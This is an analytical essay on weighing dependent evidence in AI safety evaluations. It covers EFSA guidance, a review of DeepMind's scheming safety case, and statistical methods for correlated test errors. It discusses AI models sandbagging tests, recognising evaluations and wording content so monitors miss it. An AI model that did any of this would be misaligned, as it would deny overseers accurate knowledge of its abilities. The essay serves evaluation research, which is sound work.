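*Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) sets out the framework for all scientific assessments by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The aim is to determine how much the evidence supports each possible answer to a question.

Assessors first search for evidence, choose what to include and sort it into lines of evidence, which are sets of similar type. A standalone line could answer the question by itself, while complementary lines answer it only together, as when assessors need to know both how toxic a chemical is and how much of it people consume. In the running example, the audit and the probe are standalone lines. A detector of test awareness would be complementary, because its results alone are not evidence about sabotage but change how much a clean audit counts.

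Next, assessors weigh each line of evidence for reliability and relevance. Reliability is how correct the information is. Relevance is how much the information would contribute to the answer if it were fully reliable. The probe's 20% miss rate would be unreliable if it had been measured inaccurately. If it had been measured accurately but on planted dispositions, whether it applies to natural ones would be a question of relevance.

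The guidance lets assessors choose among professional judgement, criteria for identifying causes, rating schemes and statistics. Hardy and colleagues want them to consider statistics first, because they are generally the most rigorous option, and to use judgement to cover whatever the statistics omit. For example, an ordinary meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, detects only flaws that show up as variation in the data, so it would miss a bias that all the studies share.

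Finally, assessors integrate the lines. This is what they write down, with the running example alongside:

| Step | What the assessors record | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble | How they searched, what they excluded, the lines of evidence and any that are missing | Two lines, the audit and the probe; no evidence from monitored use |
| Weigh | The methods they used and the results for each line | The miss rates, and how well they apply to natural dispositions |
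| Integrate | How they combined the lines, the answers that remain possible and the support for each | Both results are clean; the probability of a hidden disposition is 0.77% if the errors are independent |

Integration includes checking whether the lines of evidence are consistent. A well-defined question has only one correct answer, so if two lines disagree, they should differ in reliability or relevance. Hardy and colleagues warn assessors not to dismiss evidence just because it is inconsistent, since the disagreement may reveal an unnoticed flaw or show that the question combines two separate ones. This advice is useful when an audit finds no problem but the probe flags one. It helps less when both results are clean, because they would agree whether the model is safe or has evaded both tests.

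The guidance tells assessors to take account of dependence, because two dependent lines of evidence carry either more or less weight than two independent ones. It suggests drawing the reasoning as a flow chart and integrating the evidence in stages, first within each line and then between lines. Grouping similar studies into one line stops ten of them from counting as ten lines. But an audit and a probe would normally fall in different lines, and the guidance has no formula for how much to reduce their combined weight. It refers assessors to EFSA's separate guidance on uncertainty.

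If they can, assessors should express the final conclusion as a range of possible answers with probabilities. Hardy and colleagues point out that if assessors can't give any probability, each answer's probability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the assessors should ask whether the evidence supports any conclusion. They also shouldn't reduce the range to a single answer unless decision-makers have agreed how much support is enough. Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic's ratings partly for lacking such a threshold.

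Some of EFSA's standard procedures avoid combining evidence almost entirely. For chemicals in food, the outcome often comes from the single study whose result protects consumers most. AI evaluators could similarly base their decision on the most worrying test result. They would never give two clean results more weight than one, but they would raise more false alarms. In the running example, a harmless model would have a 14.5% chance of being flagged by at least one test, assuming the tests' errors are independent.

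### A vague term

Before this guidance, many authors used the term without explaining it. Weed (2005), in *Weight of Evidence*, reviewed 92 of 276 papers from 1994 to 2004 with the phrase in their title or abstract. Some used it as a metaphor for a collection of studies or an unspecified method. Others used it to mean an established method, though rarely one with numerical weights, or as a label for a conceptual framework. Weed recommended that authors fully describe the concept and their methods whenever they use the term.

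Later guidance largely adopts this remedy. EFSA requires every assessment to document what evidence the assessors considered and how they weighed and integrated it. The OECD's *Guiding Principles and Key Elements for Establishing a Weight of Evidence* (October 2019, according to Food Packaging Forum) is meant to help regulators present evidence consistently, clearly and transparently. Both organisations allow methods ranging from simple to elaborate. This documentation lets a reader trace how a panel reached its conclusion, but a second panel could follow the same steps with the same evidence and disagree.

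### An external review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) grades evidence in words. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. According to DeepMind, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. The evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

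Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0 and had little contact with DeepMind. To counter the developer's bias towards its own conclusion, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. A team with less adversarial aims might have graded the same evidence more generously.

Two of the six weighed the evidence. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison that a likelihood ratio expresses. They answered with one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. A grade describes the strength of the evidence and not the probability of the claim. The grades were:

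| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model performs poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The evidence is weaker for the claims about deployment because the model may have failed the tests for other reasons. A deployed model may have tools, permissions and memory that the tests did not include, and these could supply part of the missing ability.

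The reviewers gave most credit to two of the five stealth tests. In one, the model has to find an opportunity for subversion, hide its traces and avoid detection. In the other, it has to word prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. A very stealthy model should do well on both, so poor results support DeepMind's claim. A third test involves breaking rules over a long task, and a model might fail it merely because it plans badly.

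The remaining two tests, on patterns of oversight and on sabotaging human decisions, partly measure how persuasive the model is and how weak the oversight is. In the sabotage test, current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. In one appendix, the reviewers judge that a lack of stealth explains the results of these two tests little better than rival explanations do. In another, they call the same results weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. If they had used numbers, they would have had to decide whether the likelihood ratio was above or below 1.

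Stronger evidence about stealth would not have settled whether the model was safe. The reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers although nobody had hidden anything. If severe harm does not require stealth, even reliable evidence that a model lacks stealth has limited relevance to its safety.

### Eleven tests that amount to about three

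In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests, the model has to realise that it can't complete a task unless it changes a configuration file. Another test requires it to repair a broken tool, and the last requires it to find information in logs. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

The number of tests counted as independent can make a large difference. If failing any one test favours a lack of awareness by 1.5 to 1, eleven independent failures favour it by 86 to 1, but three favour it by only 3.4 to 1.

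Counting nine tests as one assumes that the other eight add nothing, which is probably a little too strict. The formula that Zhang and Martinez used for repeated ratings gives a rough estimate of how much they add. The nine tests would be worth about 1.8 independent tests if their results had a correlation of 0.5 given the model's true ability, and 5 if the correlation were 0.1. The reviewers judged from what each task required, which is often all that outsiders can do, and did not measure a correlation.

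Different tests can also mislead for the same reason. The situational-awareness and stealth tests all depend on the model showing what it can do, so a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could fail all sixteen. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers object that its safety case doesn't argue why sandbagging can be ruled out. DeepMind needs only one of the two abilities to be missing, so the two sets of tests look like two separate chances of being right, but sandbagging would undermine both.

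### The reviewers' reasons for publishing no numbers

The reviewers give three reasons for using words rather than numbers. Any likelihoods they assigned would have been highly subjective. The items of evidence overlapped, so they were not independent. More precise arithmetic would also not resolve the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measure the right abilities and whether the results carry over to deployment.

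The third reason is the most persuasive, since no formula can settle whether changing a configuration file is a good test of awareness. But an evaluator can still account for doubt about the test in a likelihood ratio, through the probability of the evidence under each rival explanation. The evaluator could try several values and report how much the answer changes.

The two members who did the weighing valued it because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles. But they concluded that "the outputs were not directly useful", and recommended it only if time permits. Many of the team's concerns had already emerged when the members first read the safety case separately. The count of three distinct tests is probably more useful to a developer than any of the grades, because it shows what kind of test to add.

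### Adding an internal finding

DeepMind's tests were all behavioural, and the reviewers note that it did not use interpretability methods to examine internal states. They object that behavioural tests can't distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but chooses not to act on it.

Suppose evaluators had a probe that detected whether the model recognised, during a test, that a configuration file was blocking it. They would treat the probe as a new line of evidence and assess its reliability from its error rates. They would also check the labels used to train it, since a probe trained to count a model as "aware" only when it changed the file might miss cases where the model recognised the block but left the file alone. Readings from nine similar tasks would still not count as independent findings.

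The reviewers' explanations for a failed test predict different readings:

| Explanation for the failed test | Expected probe reading |
|---|---|
| The model lacks situational awareness | No recognition |
| It recognises the obstacle but lacks the persistence or skill to remove it | Recognition |
| It recognises the obstacle but chooses not to act | Recognition |
| It would become aware only in deployment, through memory or longer prompts | No recognition |

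The probe can therefore separate a model that didn't notice from one that noticed and did nothing, but it can't show whether the second model lacked the skill to act or chose not to. To test this, evaluators could tell the model to edit the file, although a model determined to sandbag might fail again. The probe also can't rule out awareness that would arise only in deployment, unless evaluators run it under deployment-like conditions.

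If the probe has the same error rates as the one in the running example, a clean reading favours the narrow claim that the model did not recognise the obstacle by 4.5 to 1. The claim that the model lacks awareness in deployment could also be false because the last explanation is true. If that explanation accounts for half of the probability that the claim is false, a clean reading has a probability of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55 when the claim is false. The ratio is then 0.90/0.55, or about 1.6 to 1. The same reading might be rated "moderate" for the first claim and "weak" for the second, which is the pattern the reviewers found for the behavioural tests.

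### No rule for adding grades

There is no rule for adding up verbal grades. If the behavioural tests and the probe each give weak confirmation, the five categories don't determine whether the total is weak or moderate. They also don't determine how many weak confirmations would outweigh one disconfirmation.

Shiller and colleagues solved this problem in their model of consciousness by giving each phrase a number, such as 8 to 1 for "strong support". But the reviewers gave their grades no numerical ranges. Suppose "weak" meant anything between 1.2 to 1 and 3 to 1. Two weak findings could then favour safety by as much as 9 to 1 if they were independent, or as little as 1.2 to 1 if the second repeated the first. They would lower the running example's 10% probability of a hidden disposition to between 1.2% and 8.5%.

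A reviewer might reasonably grade both the clean audit and the clean probe as "moderate". Together, the two results favour safety by 14.25 to 1 if the tests are independent and by 7.1 to 1 if they have the shared misses described earlier. Kaur's rule for release, with the losses assumed earlier, requires at least 11.1 to 1. So the evaluators should release the model if the tests are independent and hold it back if they share those misses, but the grades would be the same in both cases.

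## How conclusions change with the dependence assumed

The decision to release the model in the running example depends on how often the audit and the probe miss the same bad models, and evaluators will rarely have measured this. They can still work out how much the conclusion could change, and how much dependence would change the decision.

### The range under any dependence

Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer of them happens at all. Their joint probability also cannot be less than the sum of their separate probabilities minus 1, because the chance that at least one of them happens is at most 1. For events with probabilities $a$ and $b$, these limits are the Fréchet bounds:

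$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\ \le\ P(A\text{ and }B)\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues trace the formula to George Boole in 1854 (*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, 2004). Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that the formula's bounds cannot be narrowed without information about the dependence.

The audit misses 30% of bad models and the probe misses 20%, so both miss between 0% and 20% of them, compared with 6% if their errors are independent. Harmless models pass the audit 95% of the time and the probe 90% of the time, so between 85% and 90% pass both. With a prior of 10%, the highest possible probability of $H$ after two clean results is

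$$\frac{0.1\times0.20}{0.1\times0.20+0.9\times0.85}=2.55\%$$

The lowest is 0, because if the two tests never miss the same bad model, two clean results prove that the model is harmless. The same method gives bounds for the other outcomes:

| Audit | Probe | Probability of $H$ if errors are independent | Under any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.77% | 0 to 2.55% |
| Clean | Flag | 22% | 10% to 40% |
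| Flag | Clean | 26% | 0 to 100% |
| Flag | Flag | 93% | 53% to 100% |

In the third row, where the audit flags the model and the probe does not, the probability of $H$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the probe flags every harmless model that the audit flags, no harmless model can produce this pattern, so $H$ is certain. If the audit misses every bad model that the probe misses, no bad model can produce it, so $H$ is ruled out. Evaluators who get conflicting results therefore need to know more about dependence than those who get two clean ones.

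Sometimes evaluators know only the direction of the dependence. If the tests share a cause of error, such as the model's ability to recognise a test, their errors probably coincide at least as often as they would under independence. For this case, Ferson and colleagues give narrower bounds, which replace the lower limit with the product $ab$. The probability of $H$ after two clean results is then between 0.74% and 2.53%. Knowing the direction therefore rules out the lowest probabilities of $H$ but hardly changes the highest.

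### Why a second clean result may add nothing

After a clean probe alone, the probability of $H$ is 2.41%, slightly lower than in the worst case for both tests. In that worst case, every bad model that passes the probe also passes the audit. The worst case also assumes that the two tests never raise a false alarm about the same model, so a harmless model that has passed the probe has only a 94.4% chance (0.85/0.90) of passing the audit. A clean audit is therefore slightly more probable if the model is bad, and so it raises the probability of $H$. In Littlewood and Wright's example, a favourable second argument lowered confidence for a similar reason.

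If the false alarms overlap as much as possible too, every model that passes the probe also passes the audit. The clean audit then adds no information, and the probability of $H$ stays at 2.41%.

De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study someone who understands each source separately, does not know how the sources are correlated, and wants the best payoff that can be guaranteed under any correlation. They prove that if there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, a strategy that uses a single source and ignores the rest achieves this. More complicated decisions may require several sources, but the number needed has a limit that depends only on the decision.

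Suppose that releasing a bad model costs 30 times as much as delaying a harmless one. In units of one such delay, the expected losses are:

| Rule | If errors are independent | Under the worst dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Release if the probe is clean | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Release if both tests are clean | 0.31 | 0.74 |

The probe alone has the better guarantee, but ignoring the audit gives up a large benefit if the two methods' errors are nearly independent. This is a reason to find out how dependent the errors are before relying on the probe alone.

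### How much correlation changes the decision

For two tests that return only "clean" or "flag", a single number per group of models describes the dependence completely. The correlation of misses $\rho_H$ is a convenient choice. Rearranging its definition gives the joint miss rate:

$$m_{12}=m_1m_2+\rho_H\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}=0.06+0.183\,\rho_H$$

The correlation cannot take every value between −1 and 1. With miss rates of 30% and 20%, it must lie between −0.33 and 0.76, or the joint miss rate would fall outside the Fréchet bounds. If false alarms remain independent, the results are:

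| Correlation of misses | Both tests miss | Ratio in favour of safety | Probability of $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 14.3 | 0.77% |
| 0.1 | 7.8% | 10.9 | 1.01% |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 7.4 | 1.47% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 5.6 | 1.93% |
| 0.76 (the maximum) | 20.0% | 4.3 | 2.53% |

Evaluators can also start from a decision threshold and work backwards. Suppose they will release the model only if the probability of $H$ is at most $t$. With prior $p$ and a probability $c_{12}$ that a harmless model passes both tests, the highest joint miss rate they can accept is

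$$m^*=\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{1-p}{p}\times c_{12}$$

For a threshold of 1%, the highest acceptable probability that both tests miss is (1/99) × 9 × 0.855 = 7.8%. This corresponds to a correlation between misses of (0.0777 − 0.06)/0.183, or about 0.10, so two clean results justify release only if the correlation is below that. At a threshold of 2%, the correlation could be as high as 0.53.

A correlation as small as 0.10 is hard to rule out, because detecting it with 80% probability would take roughly 800 models known to have the disposition, about ten times as many as for a correlation of 0.33. At the 2% threshold, a much smaller study could be enough.

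Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "what if" exercises of this kind for assurance cases in which assessors don't know whether subclaims are correlated. If the alternatives make a significant difference, the assessors should investigate further. The choice of rule can matter far more in such cases. In one example, the same three subclaims gave confidence from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on the rule.

### Copulas for graded results and larger sets of tests

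Real audits and probes usually produce scores, which evaluators turn into "clean" or "flag" by choosing thresholds. To model the scores themselves, statisticians use a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, start from Sklar's theorem, which says that any joint distribution has the form

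$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n)=C\big(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_n(x_n)\big)$$

where $F_j$ gives the probability that score $j$ is at most $x_j$. If a low score counts as clean, the probability that both tests miss a bad model is $C(0.3,\,0.2)$. The copula $C(u,v)=uv$ represents independence and gives 6%. The two Fréchet bounds are also copulas, $\max(0,u+v-1)$ and $\min(u,v)$.

Between these extremes there are many families of copulas, and the same stated correlation can mean different things in each. Ferson and colleagues show this with two events whose probabilities are 0.29 and 0.22. If the correlation between the events themselves is 0.2, both happen with probability 0.101. If 0.2 is instead the correlation setting in a family known as the Frank copula, the probability is 0.0695, close to the 0.0638 for independence. A "correlation of 0.3" between misses in the running example is similarly ambiguous:

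| What the 0.3 refers to | Both tests miss | Probability of $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ferson and colleagues' setting for the Frank copula | 6.8% | 0.88% |
| Correlation between normally distributed scores | 9.1% | 1.17% |
| Correlation between the misses themselves | 11.5% | 1.47% |

The first value is below the 1% threshold and the other two are above it, so a reader who knows only that evaluators assumed a correlation of 0.3 cannot tell whether the model passed.

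The normal copula in the second row becomes useful when there are many tests. For each group of models, eleven tests that return "clean" or "flag" have 2,036 free probabilities beyond their separate error rates. A normal copula needs only 55 correlations, one for each pair of tests, and fills in the rest of the dependence by assumption. It works with any distribution of each separate score.

Experts may have to supply these correlations. Clemen and Reilly describe three ways to ask for them. An expert with statistical training can judge a correlation from scatterplots. An expert can also estimate where one quantity would fall in its distribution, given the value of the other. The third way is to ask about pairs of cases. For the running example, an evaluator might choose two bad models at random and ask, "Given that the audit scores model A lower than model B, what is the probability that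 the probe does too?" If the answer is $P_C$, the correlation for the normal copula is

$$r=\sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}(2P_C-1)\Big)$$

Independence corresponds to an answer of 50%. An answer of 60% gives a correlation of 0.31 and a probability of $H$ of about 1.2%. The probability reaches the 1% threshold at an answer of about 56%, so the decision depends on a difference that few experts could judge reliably.

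Clemen and Reilly note that this question is natural for people drawn from a population but awkward for a one-time event. In their example, an expert assessing an endangered species of tree frog with only one population has to imagine a second. An expert on a single frontier model also has to imagine a population, though an expert on model organisms does not. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments in which correlations that people stated directly varied less than those derived from their other answers. Training and experience improved performance somewhat, and averaging estimates from several methods could also help.

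### How many independent tests a set is worth

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. It focuses particularly on sources that estimate the same quantity with jointly normal errors.

The simplest case has $n$ sources whose errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $r$ between every pair. The variance of their average is

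$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big(n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2\big)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

The average of $k$ independent sources has variance $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

$$k=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This is the formula applied earlier to repeated ratings by one judge. As $n$ grows, $k$ approaches a ceiling of $1/r$. Eleven tests with a correlation of 0.3 count as 11/4 = 2.75 independent tests, close to the "about three" that reviewers of DeepMind's safety case reached by reading the tasks. Another eleven tests of the same kind would raise the number only to 3.0, and the ceiling is about 3.3. Adding one test with independent errors and the same precision to the original eleven would raise it to 3.75. A developer with eleven similar tests should therefore look for a different kind of test before writing more of the same kind.

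The formula applies to estimates of a quantity, such as a model's ability on some scale. Clemen and Winkler consider normal errors a reasonable approximation in many practical cases, but the results "clean" and "flag" are not estimates with normal errors. The formula may still give nearly the right answer for two such tests. In the running example, two tests with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 1.54 independent tests. Reducing the combined weight of evidence in the same proportion gives a probability of $H$ of 1.42%, compared with the exact 1.47%.

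With more tests, the correlation between pairs no longer determines how often all of them miss. Suppose that eleven tests each miss 20% of bad models, with a correlation of 0.3 between the misses of every pair. Several situations fit this description:

| Source of the shared misses | All eleven tests miss |
|---|---|
| None, if errors were independent after all | 0.000002% |
| Bad models range smoothly from easy to hard to detect (a beta distribution) | 0.6% |
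| 7% of bad models evade every test, and misses are independent among the rest | 7.0% |

Treating the set as 2.75 independent tests gives $0.2^{2.75}$, or 1.2%, which is too high for the second row and much too low for the third. If some bad models can evade every test, as a model that always recognises tests might, adding more tests of the same kind cannot reduce the 7%. Evaluators who worry about such models should therefore estimate how common they are, because correlations between pairs of tests don't show this.

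### Ranges for several inputs at once

Evaluators are often unsure of both the error rates and the dependence. Probability bounds analysis, which Ferson and colleagues describe, carries the uncertainty about both through a calculation. Suppose the audit misses between 20% and 40% of bad models and the probe misses between 10% and 30%. If the errors are independent, the probability of $H$ after two clean results is between 0.26% and 1.54%. If the errors may have any dependence, it is between 0% and 3.8%.

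Such calculations can produce ranges that are too wide if an uncertain quantity appears more than once in a formula. In Bayes' rule, for example, the joint miss rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and it cannot be high in one and low in the other. Ferson and colleagues recommend rearranging formulas to remove repetitions. For the running example, the rearranged formula is

$$P(H\mid\text{both clean})=\frac{1}{1+9\,c_{12}/m_{12}}$$

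When evaluators do not know the exact distribution of a quantity, such as the damage from a cyberattack, probability bounds analysis encloses the cumulative distribution between a lower and an upper curve, which together form a probability box, or p-box. Adding two such quantities without assuming independence gives another p-box. Ferson and colleagues point out that knowing the correlation coefficient between two quantities generally narrows the result less than people expect, because the coefficient gives little information about the form of the dependence.

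Using bounds also avoids having to choose a copula, but it treats an implausible extreme the same as a likely value. Chen and colleagues had this problem with their panels of language models. When they allowed for every form of dependence, they got no useful bounds until they added information about accuracy.

### Including doubt about independence in the calculation

An evaluator who thinks independence is likely, but not certain, can assign a probability to the alternative. Suppose the evaluator has a doubt of $q$ about whether the misses are independent and assumes the worst if they aren't. The joint miss rate is then

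$$m_{12}=(1-q)\times0.06+q\times0.20$$

The probability of $H$ is 0.95% with 10% doubt that the misses are independent, and 1.13% with 20% doubt. It reaches 1% at about 13% doubt, so under this cautious assumption, an evaluator who is less than about 87% sure that the misses are independent cannot claim that the risk is below 1%.

Conservative Bayesian inference applies the same idea to software testing. An assessor may be able to justify only part of a prior distribution for a system's failure rate. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with that part and reports the lowest confidence any of them gives.

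For example, suppose an assessor has a confidence of $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, and wants to know whether it is at most a higher limit $b$. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the lowest possible confidence is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The prior that gives this lower bound places all the good systems at $\epsilon$, where they are most likely to fail a trial, and all the others just above $b$, where they are most likely to pass. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 trials without a failure give at least 95.7% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

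This formula still assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, remove the assumption with a model by Klotz, in which the result of one trial can affect the next. If $x$ is the failure rate and $\lambda$ is the probability that a failure follows a failure, the probability of $n$ clean trials is

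$$(1-x)\,s^{\,n-1},\qquad s=\frac{1-2x+\lambda x}{1-x}$$

Here $s$ is the probability that a clean trial is followed by another clean one. When $\lambda=x$, the trials are independent and the formula becomes $(1-x)^n$. When $\lambda=1$, every trial has the same result as the first, so a system passes all of them with probability $1-x$, however many there are. Salako and Zhao suggest two realistic reasons for such a run of successes. The tests may be unrepresentatively easy, or the reference used to judge outputs may be wrong and miss errors.

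They apply the method to the target for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power plant, a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Their three priors give initial confidence of 60%, 63% and 83% in the target, and they allow a 5% probability that the trials are positively correlated. If the trials are independent, confidence rises towards certainty as failure-free trials accumulate. With the 5% probability of positive correlation, the conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. They prove that this happens for any probability of positive correlation above zero. Allowing for negative correlation has no noticeable effect, because a system that tends to alternate between success and failure is unlikely to produce a long run of trials without failure.

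A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI model is acceptable and fails independently once in 100,000 trials. Otherwise it is bad and fails once in 1,000 trials. The last column below assumes that half of the 10% chance of a bad model belongs to one whose trials are perfectly correlated:

| Clean trials | Confidence if all trials are independent | Confidence if half of the bad cases are correlated |
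|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 94.2% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% | 86.9% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% | 0.08% |

A clean record of 10,000 trials almost rules out a bad model with independent trials but hardly changes the probability of a bad model with correlated ones. Over more trials, even an acceptable model should eventually fail. A model that fails once in 100,000 trials is very unlikely to pass a million in a row, so after a million clean trials the only plausible explanation left is a test that cannot reveal failures.

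Salako and Zhao's second paper of 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extends the method to records that include failures. It finds that a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence in a system than a record with a few. In the example above, exactly one failure in 10,000 trials would give 99.97% confidence, compared with 94.2% for none. The failure shows that the test can detect a problem and that the trials don't all have the same result. Evaluators can often get this reassurance more safely from a positive control.

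The fall to zero depends on the assumption that every system has some chance of failing. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that doubts about independence matter much less if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults. Evaluators would find it hard to justify giving much probability to a language model having a failure rate of exactly zero. The Klotz model also covers only dependence between neighbouring trials, so it does not describe prompts that share a template but appear far apart in a benchmark, or a language model that its developer updates partway through the tests. The same calculation with a more suitable statistical model would address these cases.

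### Comparing dependence with the other inputs

The prior and the error rates are uncertain too, and effort spent on dependence may be better spent on them. A simple way to compare them is to change one input at a time and keep the others at their original values. The table halves and doubles the prior and each error rate, and varies each correlation over a plausible or possible range:

| Input | Values tried | Probability of $H$ after two clean results | Value at which it reaches 1% |
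|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% to 20% | 0.37% to 1.72% | 12.6% |
| Audit's miss rate | 15% to 60% | 0.39% to 1.54% | 39% |
| Probe's miss rate | 10% to 40% | 0.39% to 1.54% | 26% |
| Correlation of misses | 0 to 0.5 | 0.77% to 1.93% | 0.10 |
| Audit's false-alarm rate | 2.5% to 10% | 0.75% to 0.82% | 27% |
| Probe's false-alarm rate | 5% to 20% | 0.73% to 0.87% | 31% |
| Correlation of false alarms | Every possible value | 0.74% to 0.78% | Never |

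After two passes, the prior, the miss rates and the correlation of misses affect the probability of $H$ by similar amounts. The false-alarm rates and the correlation of false alarms hardly matter, since harmless models usually pass both tests. After two flags, however, the correlation of false alarms alone could put the probability of $H$ anywhere from 55% to 100%.

This comparison depends on the ranges in the second column. A prior of 10% might be wrong by a factor of ten, and would then matter more than any correlation. Changing one input at a time also does not show how errors combine. With a prior of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the probability of $H$ is 4.2%, well above what either change produces alone.

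Dependence becomes much more important as the tests improve. For two tests with the same miss rate $m$, a correlation of $\rho_H$ multiplies the joint miss rate by

$$1+\rho_H\,\frac{1-m}{m}$$

If two tests each miss 30% of bad models, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses makes joint misses 1.2 times as common as independence implies. If each test misses 1%, the same correlation makes joint misses 11 times as common. Doubling a small prior probability that a model is bad roughly doubles the final probability, however good the tests are. A developer who combines several excellent tests to claim a very low risk therefore relies more on independence than one who combines mediocre tests to make a modest claim.

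### What evaluators should report

To repeat the analysis, a reader needs the joint results for models whose true state is known. If evaluators tried both tests on 100 models with a planted disposition, for example, they could report four counts:

| | Probe clean | Probe flags |
|---|---|---|
| Audit clean | 12 | 18 |
| Audit flags | 8 | 62 |

These counts give both miss rates, the joint miss rate and the correlation. A second table for harmless models gives the false alarms. Separate miss rates of 30% and 20% would not be enough to calculate the joint miss rate or the correlation, and neither would results from running each test on a different set of models. The report should also describe how researchers produced the models, because the counts may not apply to dispositions that arise naturally.

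The counts also have sampling error. With 12 joint misses in 100 models, a 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 7% to 20%. If the other inputs are correct, the probability of $H$ is between 0.9% and 2.5%, so even this study would not settle whether the model meets the 1% threshold.

If evaluators have no joint results, they should give the prior, each test's error rates and their reasons for the dependence they assumed. They should say whether a stated correlation refers to misses, false alarms or underlying scores, and which copula they used, if any. They should also report the probability of $H$ under independence, under their preferred assumption and at the Fréchet bounds, along with the decision threshold and the correlation at which the result crosses it. In the running example, readers who know that the decision changes at a correlation of 0.10 can tell whether their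 own assumption would change it without redoing the calculation.

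## Whether the methods' numbers can be trusted

Evaluators can state every assumption about dependence and still get a figure that is a poor guide to whether a system is safe. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) looked for evidence that such figures can support a decision to put a critical system into service. They reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Five use Bayesian networks, six use belief functions or related theories, and one uses weighted averages. A shorter paper followed in 2017.

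They found only two empirical tests. In one, Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students assess simple arguments, and compared the answers with the results of their method. The typical difference was between 0.66 and 1.10 steps on the verbal scale, about as large as the difference when the same student assessed the same argument twice. But Cyra and Górski had used these same answers to set the method's parameters, so the comparison probably overstates the method's accuracy. In the other test, 21 safety experts watched a presentation of Nair and colleagues' method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The remaining papers mostly offer a worked example with a plausible answer.

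Graydon and Holloway therefore looked for examples with implausible answers. They first tried to reproduce each method's own example, and succeeded for ten of the twelve. For those ten, they then changed the example but kept its formulas and used similar weights, so that nobody could easily say they had misapplied the method. Nine of the ten methods gave implausible results. They see no plausible justification for basing decisions about critical systems on these methods without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy, though they don't blame the underlying probability theories.

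### One weak claim among many strong ones

Ayoub and colleagues illustrate their belief-function method with an example that has two hazards. Graydon and Holloway's version has 21. For each of the first 20, formal verification supports the claim that engineers have eliminated the hazard. For the last, other analysis and testing support the claim that the hazard is rare enough. The first 20 claims each score 0.80 for sufficient evidence and the last scores 0.815. The top claim gets the average of all 21 scores, which is 0.801.

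Now suppose that an engineer entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so the proof doesn't show what it should. The score for that hazard drops to 0.05. The top claim gets

$$\frac{19\times0.80+0.05+0.815}{21}=0.765$$

The score has barely changed, even though one hazard now has no valid evidence. In another version, operating records show that a hazard occurs far more often than the limit allows, yet the top claim still scores 0.777.

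Dempster's rule can hide a weak claim even more than averaging can. Zeng, Lu and Zhong's method combines the evidence that a system meets each of its safety requirements. If the evidence for all four requirements is strong, the method puts 98.8% of the mass on "very high confidence" in the system. If the evidence for one of them is very weak, it still puts 97.3% there.

A failed test does not always mean the system is unsafe, since the testers may have misread a requirement. But Graydon and Holloway point out that engineers should find the cause before dismissing the failure. Engineers could use a high total as an excuse to skip that investigation.

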